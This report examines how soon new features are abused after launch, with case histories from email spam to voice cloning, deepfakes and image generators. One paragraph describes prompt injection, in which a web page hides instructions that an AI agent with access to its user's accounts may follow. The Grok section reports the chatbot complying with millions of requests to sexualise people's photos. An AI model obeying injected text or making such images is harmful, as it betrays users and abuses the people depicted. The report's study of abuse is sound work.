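# How quickly new technology features are abused after launch, and how to forecast it

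## What counts as abuse of a new feature, and when does the clock start and stop?

On 23 January 2023, the British start-up ElevenLabs opened a public test version of a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording, Gizmodo reported. Six days later, users of the web forum 4chan were posting clips, apparently made with that tool, of Emma Watson's and other celebrities' voices saying racist and violent things, according to Vice.

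A new feature is a capability that a product did not offer before. Abuse, or misuse, is the deliberate use of a feature to harass, defraud or attack others, including the feature's own users. The lag is the time from the feature's release to its abuse. Lags run from days to years, and people who design safeguards, staff fraud teams or write rules for new products have to guess them in advance. Past cases could help, but measuring their lags requires a start, an end and a rule for what counts as abuse, and reasonable people can choose each of these differently.

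### Five dates

Researchers often demonstrate a harm before anyone commits it. A demonstration has no victim and proves only that abuse is possible. In model extraction, for example, an attacker copies an AI model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to state that their rules for reporting flaws covered it, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Neither date shows when a criminal first used the technique, or whether one ever did.

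Release is the first day people outside the developer and its chosen testers can use the feature. An announcement does not count (ElevenLabs had been promoting its voice system earlier that January). Release is harder to date when one capability has several releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of AI release decisions, cites evaluations in which the leading open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. An abuser who finds the closed product too well guarded may wait for the open one. A lag counted from the first release then includes both the wait for an unguarded copy and the time the abuser needed to do something with it. The same paper warns against treating such quantities as one.

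The first recorded abuse after release is the earliest documented case with a real victim or target. The first large-scale abuse can come years later, and a lot of confusion about whether abuse is "fast" comes from quoting one date as if it were the other.

The operator's response is the last of the five. ElevenLabs acknowledged misuse a week after release, and on day nine it announced that free users would no longer be able to create custom voices, according to an update to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). Researchers like to use response dates because companies publish them, but these dates depend on how closely a company watches its product as well as on what abusers do.

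### How large is large-scale?

Large-scale abuse means abuse with at least 1,000 recorded victims, abusive items or compromised accounts, or abuse that made the operator restrict or withdraw the feature. The threshold of 1,000 is a convention, and a different threshold would give different answers.

Adjusting incident counts can change when deepfake abuse appears to have started. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers build mostly from news reports. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The researchers then adjusted the counts for media attention and the availability of tools. They approximated availability by the popularity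 of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the adjusted series, the break came in March 2022.

| Rule for stopping the clock | Date for deepfakes |
|---|---|
| One recorded incident | March 2017 |
| Lasting break in the adjusted series | March 2022 |
| Visible surge in the raw counts | 2023 |
| 1,000 separate database entries | Not reached by September 2025 |

Deepfakes come from many related tools with no single release date, so these are calendar dates rather than lags. Even so, the date changes by five years or more depending on which rule is used.

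The bottom row shows an easy mistake, which is to count database entries when the threshold refers to victims, items or accounts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that some entries in the same database cover hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. In their analysis of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (not abuse, but the counting problem is the same), twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. One entry can therefore cross the threshold alone, while hundreds of small ones may not.

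The clause about operators has its own weakness, because a company less attentive than ElevenLabs would have shown a longer lag for identical abuse. ElevenLabs meets the clause on day nine, although AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) noted that the firm gave no details of the misuse cases, so there was nothing to count. Some features have no operator, so only the count can apply to them. Abraham and colleagues write that programmers had copied deepfake software thousands of times on GitHub before any authority could govern it, and nobody can recall those copies.

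### Who attacks whom, and why

People can abuse a feature by using it against outsiders, as the 4chan users did with cloned voices, or by attacking the people who use it. The second kind of abuse is a clear risk for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page for its user may follow them while it has access to the user's accounts.

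Criminologists make a similar but not identical distinction. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), written for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, separates crimes against the machine, such as breaking into a system, from crimes that use it. Classifying abuse by its victim works better for measuring lags, because the two forms need different conditions. A harasser needs one account and a target, while someone who preys on a feature's users needs the feature to have users, preferably many.

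An agent that attacks someone when nobody asked it to is a different problem from abuse by people. That is why *Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021) puts "crimes by AI" in a separate category and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates malfunctions from malicious use.

Motives for abuse fall roughly into amusement or harassment, profit, and the purposes of states. These can overlap, as when someone uses intimate images for blackmail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the documented misuses of AI-generated content, though systematic data on how common these harms are remain limited. It also finds that both criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. Trolls want an audience and post the evidence themselves, while fraudsters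 want to go unnoticed until they have the money, and a state's hackers may want never to be noticed. The earliest recorded abuse of a feature will therefore tend to be the kind meant to be seen, whether or not it came first.

### What criminology predicts

Criminologists were thinking about products and offenders well before generative AI, and three of their ideas bear on lags.

In The Engineer's *Crime fighters*, the British criminologist Ken Pease described a recurring sequence that he called the crime harvest. A company designs a product with little thought for crime, a wave of offences follows, and the company then adds a fix, usually a partial one. His oldest example is the Penny Black postage stamp. The Post Office cancelled it with a red ink that dissolved in water, so Victorians washed the ink off and reused the stamp. The Penny Red, cancelled in permanent black ink, soon replaced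 it. Mobile phones followed the same pattern because they were small, valuable and easy to clone.

The crime harvest model predicts that release is followed by abuse and then by a response, with a short lag between release and abuse, but it does not specify how short. Paul Ekblom, then a researcher at Britain's Home Office, wrote that a crime harvest "soon" follows such products. His *Future Imperfect* opens with a borough that introduces wheeled rubbish bins and has more burglaries within weeks, because burglars climb on the bins and hide loot in them. Pease himself gave a reason to expect longer lags in some cases. He argued that thieves favour products that a moderate number of people own, because there is no market for stolen ones when few people own them and little demand when everybody does. By that reasoning, theft should lag behind adoption. The argument applies fairly well to attacks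 on a feature's users but poorly to harassment, where the abuser has nothing to resell.

Ekblom's own contribution is the idea of an arms race, in which offenders and preventers adapt to each other and any balance lasts only until the next invention. Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, gives the safe as the classic case, with thermic lances and diamond-tipped drills on one side and manganese steel, heat-conducting copper and connected alarms on the other. On this view a feature has a series of lags, one after each countermeasure, and the first need not resemble the rest. Credit card fraud fits this pattern. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that losses fell after card companies tightened the rules for authorizing purchases and delivered new cards more securely, then rose again as offenders moved to counterfeiting and to sales where nobody sees the card. A forecaster who recorded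 only the first wave would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. But the arms race idea doesn't help much in predicting when abuse will happen, and Ekblom concedes that an evolutionary approach offers "no clear ability to predict in detail" what attackers will do next.

Sam McQuade, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, was more ambitious. In his account a new crime starts out rare and poorly understood, becomes an "adaptive" crime as others copy and vary it, and ends as ordinary crime once police and lawmakers have caught up. McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, calls this a technology crime wave and argues that researchers could in theory measure and predict such waves. He proposes a formula for their size:

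magnitude = (complexity × intensity × diffusion) / (recognition × understanding)

Complexity reflects factors such as the number of suspects, victims, jurisdictions and technical systems involved. Intensity reflects the harm done and the public outrage. Diffusion reflects how often and how widely the crime occurs in a given period. Recognition and understanding refer to how well the authorities recognize and understand the crime.

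This predicts that abuse will start slowly, accelerate through copying, and then decline. It also implies an alternative to the 1,000-case threshold, in which a wave begins to form when, for example, seven slight variations of a new crime occur within thirty months. McQuade admits that his number is arbitrary, and 1,000 is arbitrary too. Seven cases are much easier to find than 1,000, so his rule would usually stop the clock earlier.

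McQuade's claim to predict is weaker than it sounds. He gives no scales for the five factors and doesn't apply the formula to any actual wave. Recognition is in the denominator, so the result grows without limit as recognition approaches zero, which is also when there are no data for the numerator. His wave also begins with the first offence, so the theory doesn't cover how long after release that offence comes, which is what a company about to launch something most needs to know.

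### Why the records mislead

A record of abuse gives the date when somebody noticed it, which can be later than when it began. One reason, according to McQuade, is that police have no training or experience to help them recognise a truly new crime. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough estimate of the delay. It assembled 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, 43% of them involving malicious actors or misuse. For incidents with a known start of harm and a known database listing date, the listing came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 5 to 485 days.

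That figure covers all AI incidents, including accidents, and is probably a little too high, because when the researchers knew only the month or year an incident began, they used the first day of that period. Still, an error of this size can greatly distort a short lag. Suppose abuse begins 20 days after release, but the record dates it 117 days later. The apparent lag is then 137 days, nearly seven times the true one. The same error would matter little if the abuse had begun in the fifth year after release.

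Subtracting 117 days in every case would not work either, because reporting delays vary by technology. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days, but the curve they fitted implies a median of only about 17, so a few very late reports raise the mean. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. That is plausible for a fake posted in public, but we can infer little from it about abuse that works only while it stays hidden.

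Some events never reach the record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, and those reports offer a rare check on the AI Incident Database, which relies on the news. From January 2019, the state's files show at least one collision every month, while the database had no incident in more than half of the months that Abraham and colleagues compared. These are accidents, not abuse, but abusers have more reason to hide than car companies do, and no law requires them to report what they did. An empty record for a new feature is therefore weak evidence that nobody has abused it. Statistical methods can partly correct for missing cases, provided some of them surface later.

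Late detection makes lags look longer than they are, while relying on famous cases makes them look shorter. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm enters a database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the report is then picked up and judged to be within the database's scope. Acute, dramatic and novel harms to vocal English-speaking victims are more likely to get through than slow, diffuse ones. News coverage is the main filter, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that it favours the surprising or controversial. Abuse in launch week is newsworthy because of the launch. The two distortions do not cancel, because late detection adds months to the measured lags of recorded abuses, while selection keeps slow abuses out of the record.

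A recorded case of abuse may still not show how soon after launch the abuse began. Of the 3,828 misuse incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 1,706 name no organisation that provided or deployed the AI system. Without a known product, there is usually no release date from which to measure the lag. Abuse of older features is also hard to identify, because official crime statistics keep the same label while the method behind the crime changes, as Ekblom and Pease (2014) observe in *Innovation and Crime Prevention*. When offenders start using a feature in its tenth year, for example, the police record the crime as fraud.

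## How long did email, app stores and other earlier platforms take to attract mass abuse?

People had been sending email for about seven years before the first recorded mass advertisement, and for about 25 years before unwanted mail became a serious problem for internet providers. Google's app store had its first mass infection after 28 months, and Apple's after seven years. Abuse of other features began much sooner, including Twitter's paid verification, which impostors exploited on the day it launched.

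### Email

Email between computers began in 1971, when the engineer Ray Tomlinson sent messages across ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet. A computer on ARPANET had to read every message addressed to it, so a faulty machine elsewhere could swamp it. Jon Postel, one of the network's leading engineers, described this problem in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975) and suggested letting computers refuse messages from sources that were misbehaving or "simply annoying". He was thinking mainly of malfunctions, and the first known mass advertisement by email came two and a half years later.

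That advertisement came from Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), in May 1978. DEC wanted to show its new computers to people on the US west coast, so Thuerk and an engineer, Carl Gartley, took addresses from the printed ARPANET directory and had them typed in. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reports that the mail program accepted only 320 addresses and the rest spilled into the body of the message, so the two men sent it again to those who had missed it. CJR's *And that's the way it was* (2013) puts the number of recipients at 393. If The Mary Sue's *Today in History* is right that ARPANET had about 2,600 users then, Thuerk reached roughly 15% of them.

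Thuerk's DEC message was an honest invitation to a product demonstration, which is a mild sort of abuse, and decades later he maintained that he had done nothing wrong. One user at the University of Utah complained that the message had shut down his computer system, but Thuerk told Templeton that only three copies went there and that the disks must have been nearly full already. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran ARPANET, called the message a "flagrant violation" of the rule that reserved the network for government business, and complained to Thuerk's boss. The message is the first recorded case of spam, or unsolicited bulk messaging, but only arguably the first abuse. It had well under 1,000 recipients, and the network was so small that a much larger mailing was hardly possible.

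Little abuse followed for about sixteen years. Templeton credits the rule against commercial use, which people on the network came to know well. *Spam!* (Cranor and LaMacchia, 1998) describes the unwanted mail of this period as mostly pranks, chain letters and messages sent to the wrong list, with commercial mail "quite rare". The rule probably helped, since an offender was easy to identify and had an employer to answer to. But a spammer would also have found very few customers in those years, and the record isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

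The next famous case happened on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups that dates from about 1980. On 12 April 1994 the immigration lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised their services for the US green card lottery in at least 5,500 groups, according to History of Information's *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"*. Three months earlier somebody had posted a religious warning to every available group. Either episode meets the threshold for large-scale abuse, about fourteen years after Usenet began. Neither shows when email reached that threshold, although histories of spam often treat Usenet and email together.

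The best date for email is the spring of 1996. By then, Cranor and LaMacchia report, spam made up a significant part of the mail reaching customers of the major internet providers, and some providers had begun to act against it. Bulk mailers must have passed 1,000 messages earlier, so 1996 is the latest possible date. Cranor and LaMacchia's own measurements show that 1,000 is a low threshold. They studied parts of the AT&T and Lucent company networks that received about 70,000 messages a week from the internet. In late April 1997, when spam was at most 5% of that mail, the filters there blocked 2.5% of it, or about 1,750 messages a week.

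Spam's share of email varied between networks in 1997. At America Online (AOL) it was about 30% on most days in the spring and early summer. In July Cranor and LaMacchia found around 10% on the corporate network and under 2% at a large internet provider. They suspect that bulk mailers found AOL addresses easier to collect. A few senders also accounted for much of the spam. When one company, Cyber Promotions, lost its internet connection that autumn, the spam rate at AT&T and Lucent dropped noticeably, but it began rising again in October.

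Spam took several more years to make up most email. The filtering company Brightmail classed 7% of email as spam in April 2001 and more than 48% in June 2003, according to ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2003). ClickZ reported that the figure reached 50% the following month. Consumers forwarded 10,000 examples of spam a day to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2001 and more than 130,000 a day two years later. By April 2004, another security company, MessageLabs, put spam at 82% of American email, according to Datamation (2004). Each company measured its own customers' mail, so the percentages aren't precisely comparable, but spam's share was clearly rising. Measuring the lag to the point when spam became half of all email would give almost 32 years instead of 25.

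Email had far more users than when Thuerk sent his message. Pew Research Center estimated that about 117 million American adults used email in 2003, some 45,000 times the number of people on ARPANET in 1978. The ban on commercial use had ended when the internet opened to business in the mid-1990s. Sending had also become cheaper and easier. Thuerk's side had typed in every address by hand, but by 1998 software could collect addresses from web pages and Usenet, and some services would send 100,000 messages for under $200. At $200, a seller who makes $20 on each sale breaks even with ten buyers, or one recipient in 10,000.

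Senders could also hide. Cranor and LaMacchia stress how easily a bulk mailer could get a new name or forge an old one, so calling a sender's boss was useless as a deterrent. Senders also now had many things to sell to strangers. Of 400 spam messages that Cranor and LaMacchia's team examined from the spring of 1997, 36% advertised money-making opportunities such as pyramid schemes. Another 10% advertised bulk mailing itself, including address lists and software, so some spammers were recruiting others.

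Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Spam could flourish on so little revenue because other people bore nearly all the costs. It declined somewhat when better ways to advertise appeared. Kaspersky, a security company, found that spam's share of email fell to 72.1% in 2012, the lowest in five years. Kaspersky also estimated that each click cost an advertiser about $4.45 through spam and about 10 cents through a Facebook advertisement, according to Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013).

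Of these changes, the fall in cost probably explains the least of the 25 years, since sending a message was already nearly free in 1978, apart from the labor of typing. Commercial opening fits the timing better, because mass spam followed it within a year or two. The lag could arguably be measured from that opening. In the argument over the DEC message, the programmer Mark Crispin described ARPANET as open to "pretty much a select group of people". On that view, email had a very long private trial, and large-scale abuse came soon after it opened more widely. A forecaster who cites the 25 years as proof that abuse is slow should say which release the figure starts from.

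### App stores

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008. Google opened Android Market, its app store for Android phones, on 22 October 2008, the day the first Android phone went on sale, as Google announced in *Android Market* (2008). Apple reviewed each app before listing it. Google charged developers a one-time fee of $25 and then made their apps available "without further validation or approval", according to Engadget's *Android Market open for business, revenue details emerge* (2008). The two stores are a natural comparison for anyone designing a new marketplace, including one for AI agent add-ons, although the phones also differed in other ways.

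Sources disagree about whether the first recorded case of abuse on Android Market was fraud. A developer called 09Droid uploaded apps that posed as mobile banking programs in the first week of December 2009, according to a credit union's warning quoted in Softpedia's *Malicious software distributed as mobile banking application* (2010). Softpedia described the apps as tools for stealing passwords. But eWeek's *Google Removes Suspicious Mobile Apps from Android Market* reported that, according to people with direct knowledge of the case, the apps had not stolen or misused anything. Google's spokesperson cited only a rule against using other firms' trademarks. If 09Droid was a fraudster, the first abuse came 13 months after Android Market launched.

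If not, the next candidate is FakePlayer. Zhou and Jiang, in *Dissecting Android Malware*, call it the first Android malware, meaning software written to harm the people who install it, and date its discovery to August 2010. That would make the lag 22 months, though it measures abuse of Android phones in general and not necessarily of Google's store. In June 2010, Google remotely deleted two free apps from customers' phones, as Cannings (2010) told developers in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*. That event shouldn't be counted because a security researcher had written the apps as a demonstration, according to Claburn (2011) in *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch*.

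Large-scale abuse is much easier to date. On the evening of 1 March 2011, Google learned of 58 malicious apps in Android Market, which became known as DroidDream. People had downloaded them to 260,000 devices, according to VentureBeat's *Google launches counterattack on malware with fixes and remote kill*. The apps exploited flaws that affected only versions of Android before 2.2.2. Google believed that the attackers had obtained only device identifiers and the version of Android, although they could have taken more (Cannings, 2011, *An Update on Android Market Security*). The company deleted the apps remotely, called in law enforcement and sent affected phones a repair tool.

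The attackers adapted within weeks. Zhou and Jiang report that before the end of March researchers had found malware in a doctored copy of that same repair tool. In May a modified DroidDream turned up in 26 apps in the official store. The security company Lookout estimated that it affected between 30,000 and 120,000 users, eWeek reported. Lookout found it only because a developer noticed altered copies of his app on sale under another account. Zhou and Jiang list five new families of Android malware for all of 2010 and nine for July 2011 alone.

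The rush of Android malware came in 2011 rather than 2009 partly because criminals were mostly copying existing apps. Of the 1,260 malware samples that Zhou and Jiang collected, 86% were legitimate apps that criminals had republished with malicious code added. That method needs popular apps to copy and many people looking for them. Android Market opened with just over 50 apps and had 200,000 by May 2011, and Zhou and Jiang cite a tripling of smartphone shipments over three years. Attackers also borrowed tools. In *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild*, Felt, Finifter and colleagues (2011) found four pieces of malware that used hobbyists' published methods for taking full control of a phone, which were meant to let owners customise their own devices.

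Apple's store did better over the same period. Felt and colleagues collected all the malware they could find that had spread on three phone systems between January 2009 and June 2011. They counted 18 pieces for Android, 24 for Nokia's Symbian and four for the iPhone. Apple's reviewers had approved none of the four, which all appeared within one month of 2009, and one of them only changed the phone's wallpaper. The count excludes what the researchers call grayware, and Apple had approved some of these working apps that collect more about their users than the users might like.

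Review was only part of the reason for the difference. Symbian also reviewed and signed apps, and almost a third of the Symbian malware got past that process. Two other features of the iPhone helped. First, it asked its owner to confirm every text message that an app tried to send, which Android and Symbian did not. Of the 46 pieces of malware in the survey, 24 made money by sending texts or placing calls to premium-rate numbers, which were charged to the victim's phone bill. Second, an iPhone owner had to break the phone's built-in protections to install anything from outside the App Store. Of Zhou and Jiang's 49 malware families, 35 circulated only in unofficial Android stores, so they would have had no ordinary route onto an iPhone even if Apple's review had been lax.

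In January 2010, Ullrich (2010) judged in *Fake Android Application* that an app like 09Droid could probably get past Apple too. Ullrich was proved right in July 2012, when Kaspersky reported Find and Call, an app that copied its users' address books and sent text messages to the people in them. It is usually described as the first malware in the App Store, which had opened four years earlier. A year later, researchers demonstrated a deeper weakness with an app called Jekyll, described in the lecture notes *netsec lec L11*. They built in flaws that looked like innocent mistakes, then triggered them remotely after the app was approved to make it do things no reviewer had seen.

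The mass infection of September 2015, known as XcodeGhost, spread through tampered copies of Xcode, the program developers use to build iPhone apps. Someone had put these copies on unofficial download sites in China. Honest developers used them and unknowingly shipped infected apps under their own names, and Apple approved the apps. According to internal Apple emails disclosed in a 2021 court case, 128 million users were affected. Apple's review had kept out crude fakes for years, but it offered little protection against malicious code inside apps from trusted companies. The longer lag did not mean a smaller event, since the number of users XcodeGhost affected was around 500 times the number of devices DroidDream affected.

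### Twitter, AirTags and Zoom

A blue tick next to a name on Twitter used to mean that the company had checked who was behind a prominent account. On 9 November 2022, Twitter began giving the tick to anyone who paid $7.99 a month, with no real check of identity. That same day, impostors with paid ticks posed as the basketball player LeBron James and as Nintendo. On 10 November, a fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was free, and the drug company had to apologise for the confusion. Twitter suspended new subscriptions on 11 November. This counts as large-scale abuse within two days of launch. The abusers already had an audience, because hundreds of millions of people used Twitter and had learned to trust the tick.

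The Apple AirTag, a coin-sized tracker for finding lost keys and bags, took months to attract mass abuse. It went on sale on 30 April 2021 with some protection against stalking, such as alerts to iPhone owners when someone else's tag was travelling with them. A Washington Post columnist soon showed, in a test with a colleague, that a stalker could get around the safeguards. Police in York Region, Ontario, later said that thieves had been hiding AirTags on expensive cars since September 2021. Reports of stalking multiplied that winter. In April 2022 the technology site Motherboard published eight months of records from eight American police departments, in which 150 reports mentioned AirTags. In 50 of those cases, a woman had called the police because her phone warned her of a tag that wasn't hers.

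Those figures are well short of 1,000 victims, but they cover only eight departments, and victims without an iPhone were less likely to get a warning. In February 2022, Apple added new warnings and promised better alerts, but it didn't restrict what the tag could do. The first recorded abuse of AirTags can be dated to within a few months, but there is no firm date for large-scale abuse.

Zoom, the video-calling service, launched in January 2013, but strangers only began intruding on its meetings in large numbers in March 2020. Anyone with a meeting's link or number had long been able to join it and, by default, could usually share their screen with everybody there. The pandemic then brought many more people to Zoom. By the company's count, daily meeting participants rose from at most 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. On 30 March the FBI's Boston office warned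 of intrusions into two online classes in Massachusetts, including one in which a stranger shouted the teacher's home address. From 5 April Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many of its users.

Mass abuse of Zoom began seven years after its release, one of the longest delays on record, but only a few weeks after its adoption jumped. People had surely intruded on some meetings before 2020, but nobody recorded it, for the same reasons that all early records are thin. Email also raises the problem of which date to count from, because its opening to the public, rather than its invention, seems to have set off mass abuse. If a product's audience can multiply suddenly, a few quiet years after launch are weak evidence that the next year will be quiet too.

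The table below gives all the dates and lags. A question mark means the date is uncertain, because people dispute what happened or an earlier case may have gone unrecorded.

| Feature | Release | First recorded abuse | Large-scale abuse | Lag to first recorded abuse | Lag to large-scale abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1971 | May 1978 (?) | Spring 1996 (?) | About 7 years | About 25 years |
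| Usenet | 1980 (?) | January 1994 (?) | January 1994 | Up to 14 years | About 14 years |
| Apple App Store | July 2008 | July 2012 (?) | September 2015 | 4 years | 7 years |
| Android Market | 22 October 2008 | December 2009 (?) | 1 March 2011 | 13 months | 28 months |
| Zoom meetings | January 2013 | March 2020 (?) | 5 April 2020 | 7 years | 7 years |
| Apple AirTag | 30 April 2021 | September 2021 (?) | Not established | 5 months | Unknown |
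| Twitter paid verification | 9 November 2022 | 9 November 2022 | 11 November 2022 | Same day | 2 days |

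## How soon were voice cloning and image generators abused?

Harassers began misusing ElevenLabs's voice cloning tool within six days of its public launch. Some image tools were abused from launch because their makers built them to produce fake nudes. The first reported fraud with a cloned voice came almost four years before ElevenLabs's public launch, but there is still no good date for when such fraud became common.

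### Cloned voices

Vice connected the 4chan clips of 29 January 2023 to ElevenLabs because a post with a wide selection of them also linked to the company's test version. When ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse the next day, it said it could trace any clip to the user who had made it. Lajka (2023) reports in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* that people could at first clone voices for free and anonymously. ElevenLabs considered asking for full identification or checking every cloning request by hand, but first chose the milder step of requiring payment details.

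That did little to contain the technique. Within three weeks of the release, hundreds of thousands of people had watched a doctored video in which President Biden seemed to attack transgender people. Free software with the same abilities was already online, and Lajka reports that Associated Press journalists used one such program to imitate Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. A year later, a new ElevenLabs customer could clone voices for an introductory price of only $1 a month, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*.

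Fraudsters had started much earlier. In March 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a caller he took for his boss at the German parent company told him to. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, believed the caller had used voice-generating software, though its account is the main evidence for that. That summer, the security company Symantec said it knew of three similar attacks. Nobody has publicly identified the software used, so the time between its release and these attacks is unknown.

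The best-known deception with a cloned voice followed in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and 404 Media reports that it was made with ElevenLabs's tools. The Federal Communications Commission later fined Kramer $6 million.

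The robocall came 363 days after ElevenLabs's release. It easily passes the threshold of 1,000 abusive items, whereas the 4chan clips qualify only because the company imposed a restriction on day nine. The product's lag is therefore nine days if the restriction counts, but about a year if only the number of abusive items does. ElevenLabs responded to the robocall by banning the cloning of certain "no-go voices", including those of politicians running for office, but 404 Media still found a way to clone Biden's voice.

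The start of large-scale financial fraud is harder to date. Early in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fabricated colleagues, but one case doesn't show when such fraud became widespread. In a 2023 survey of about 7,000 adults by the security company McAfee, a tenth said that someone had tried a voice-cloning scam on them. If they were right, mass abuse had begun no later than a few months after ElevenLabs opened. But the figure may be too high, because people usually can't tell whether software or an actor produced a caller's voice, and McAfee sells protection against scams.

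Official loss figures also give almost no indication of when losses from voice cloning began. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that total covers every kind of impostor, most of whom don't need a cloned voice. It is an upper limit on reported impostor losses that involved voice cloning.

Harassment and fraud therefore followed different timelines, and a forecast that treats "voice-cloning abuse" as a single event will be badly wrong about one of them. The 4chan users could start as soon as the tool was free and easy to use, because recordings of celebrities are everywhere and they had nothing more to do after posting the clips. A fraudster also had to find a suitable voice, a person who would trust it and a way to collect the money. Criminals willing to take that trouble didn't have to wait for a consumer product,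 which is why the first fraud case came earlier. The growth of fraud is much less visible, partly because victims may never learn how the voice was made.

### Face swaps and DeepNude

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of actresses. He built his method from freely available machine-learning software. In January 2018 another user released FakeApp, a program that let people without programming skills do the same. Reddit banned the main forum for these videos on 7 February, when it had about 90,000 subscribers.

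The lag from FakeApp's release to the first abuse is negative, because the inventor was the first abuser and had already misused the technique before this more convenient version came out. With email and the App Store, by contrast, abusers took over something others had built for ordinary purposes. By December 2018 the company Deeptrace had counted almost 8,000 deepfake videos online, and in its survey the following year 96% were pornographic. Large-scale abuse therefore began at most 11 months after FakeApp's release, and probably sooner.

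On 23 June 2019, an anonymous developer launched DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Vice's technology site Motherboard wrote about it on 26 June, and the developer withdrew it the next day. It therefore meets the threshold for large-scale abuse after four days, although few people had heard of it for most of that time. The withdrawal had little effect because buyers had copies. In 2020 the company Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) investigated a bot on the messaging service Telegram that apparently ran on a version of the same software. By the end of July that year, the bot had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

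A forecaster could reasonably leave both tools out of a reference class for ordinary products, since a tool designed for abuse will be abused almost as soon as it launches. But because of these tools, by 2020 at the latest, anyone releasing a general image editor could know that there was heavy demand for this particular misuse.

### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. It published the model's files, so users could run it on their own computers and switch off its filter for sexual images. Two days later, TechCrunch reported the first recorded abuse, several 4chan threads devoted to fake nudes of celebrities. Some of the abuse may have predated the official release, because the files had already leaked to 4chan.

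AI-generated child abuse imagery took longer to be documented. In September 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and has it removed, examined a single dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 images that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 illegal under British law. They could not establish which program had made each image, but offenders on the forum favoured openly available models, most of all Stable Diffusion.

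Large-scale abuse therefore began no later than 13 months after release, and probably sooner. The charity later recorded a second wave as video generators caught up with image generators. It found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The same group of offenders seems to have taken up each new capability after it arrived.

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion also widened the range of victims. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) compares 4chan with MrDeepFakes, a leading marketplace for deepfake pornography until it closed in 2025. Creators on MrDeepFakes uploaded videos they had made, and the site's rules allowed only celebrities as targets. On 4chan, anonymous users ask others to make images of anyone they choose.

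### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, formerly Twitter. Users can talk to it privately in an app or on a website, or mention @Grok in a public conversation, where everyone can see its reply. In late December 2025, X users began asking @Grok in huge numbers to undress people in photographs, and it often did.

Sources disagree about when the feature behind this episode launched. According to the companies' account in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI rolled out an "Edit Image" button on 23 and 24 December. Musk promoted it on 25 December, in a post that PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduced. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported a day later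 that the button had reached the web after the app. The Independent's date of 29 December can't be right, because xAI told the commissioner that it had begun investigating abuse on the 28th. @Grok also posted an apology that day for an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder to count the images that @Grok posted. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Requests reportedly peaked on 2 January, at 199,612. That is less than half the average of about 490,000 images a day over those nine days, so it presumably covers only some kinds of request.

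Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, also conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

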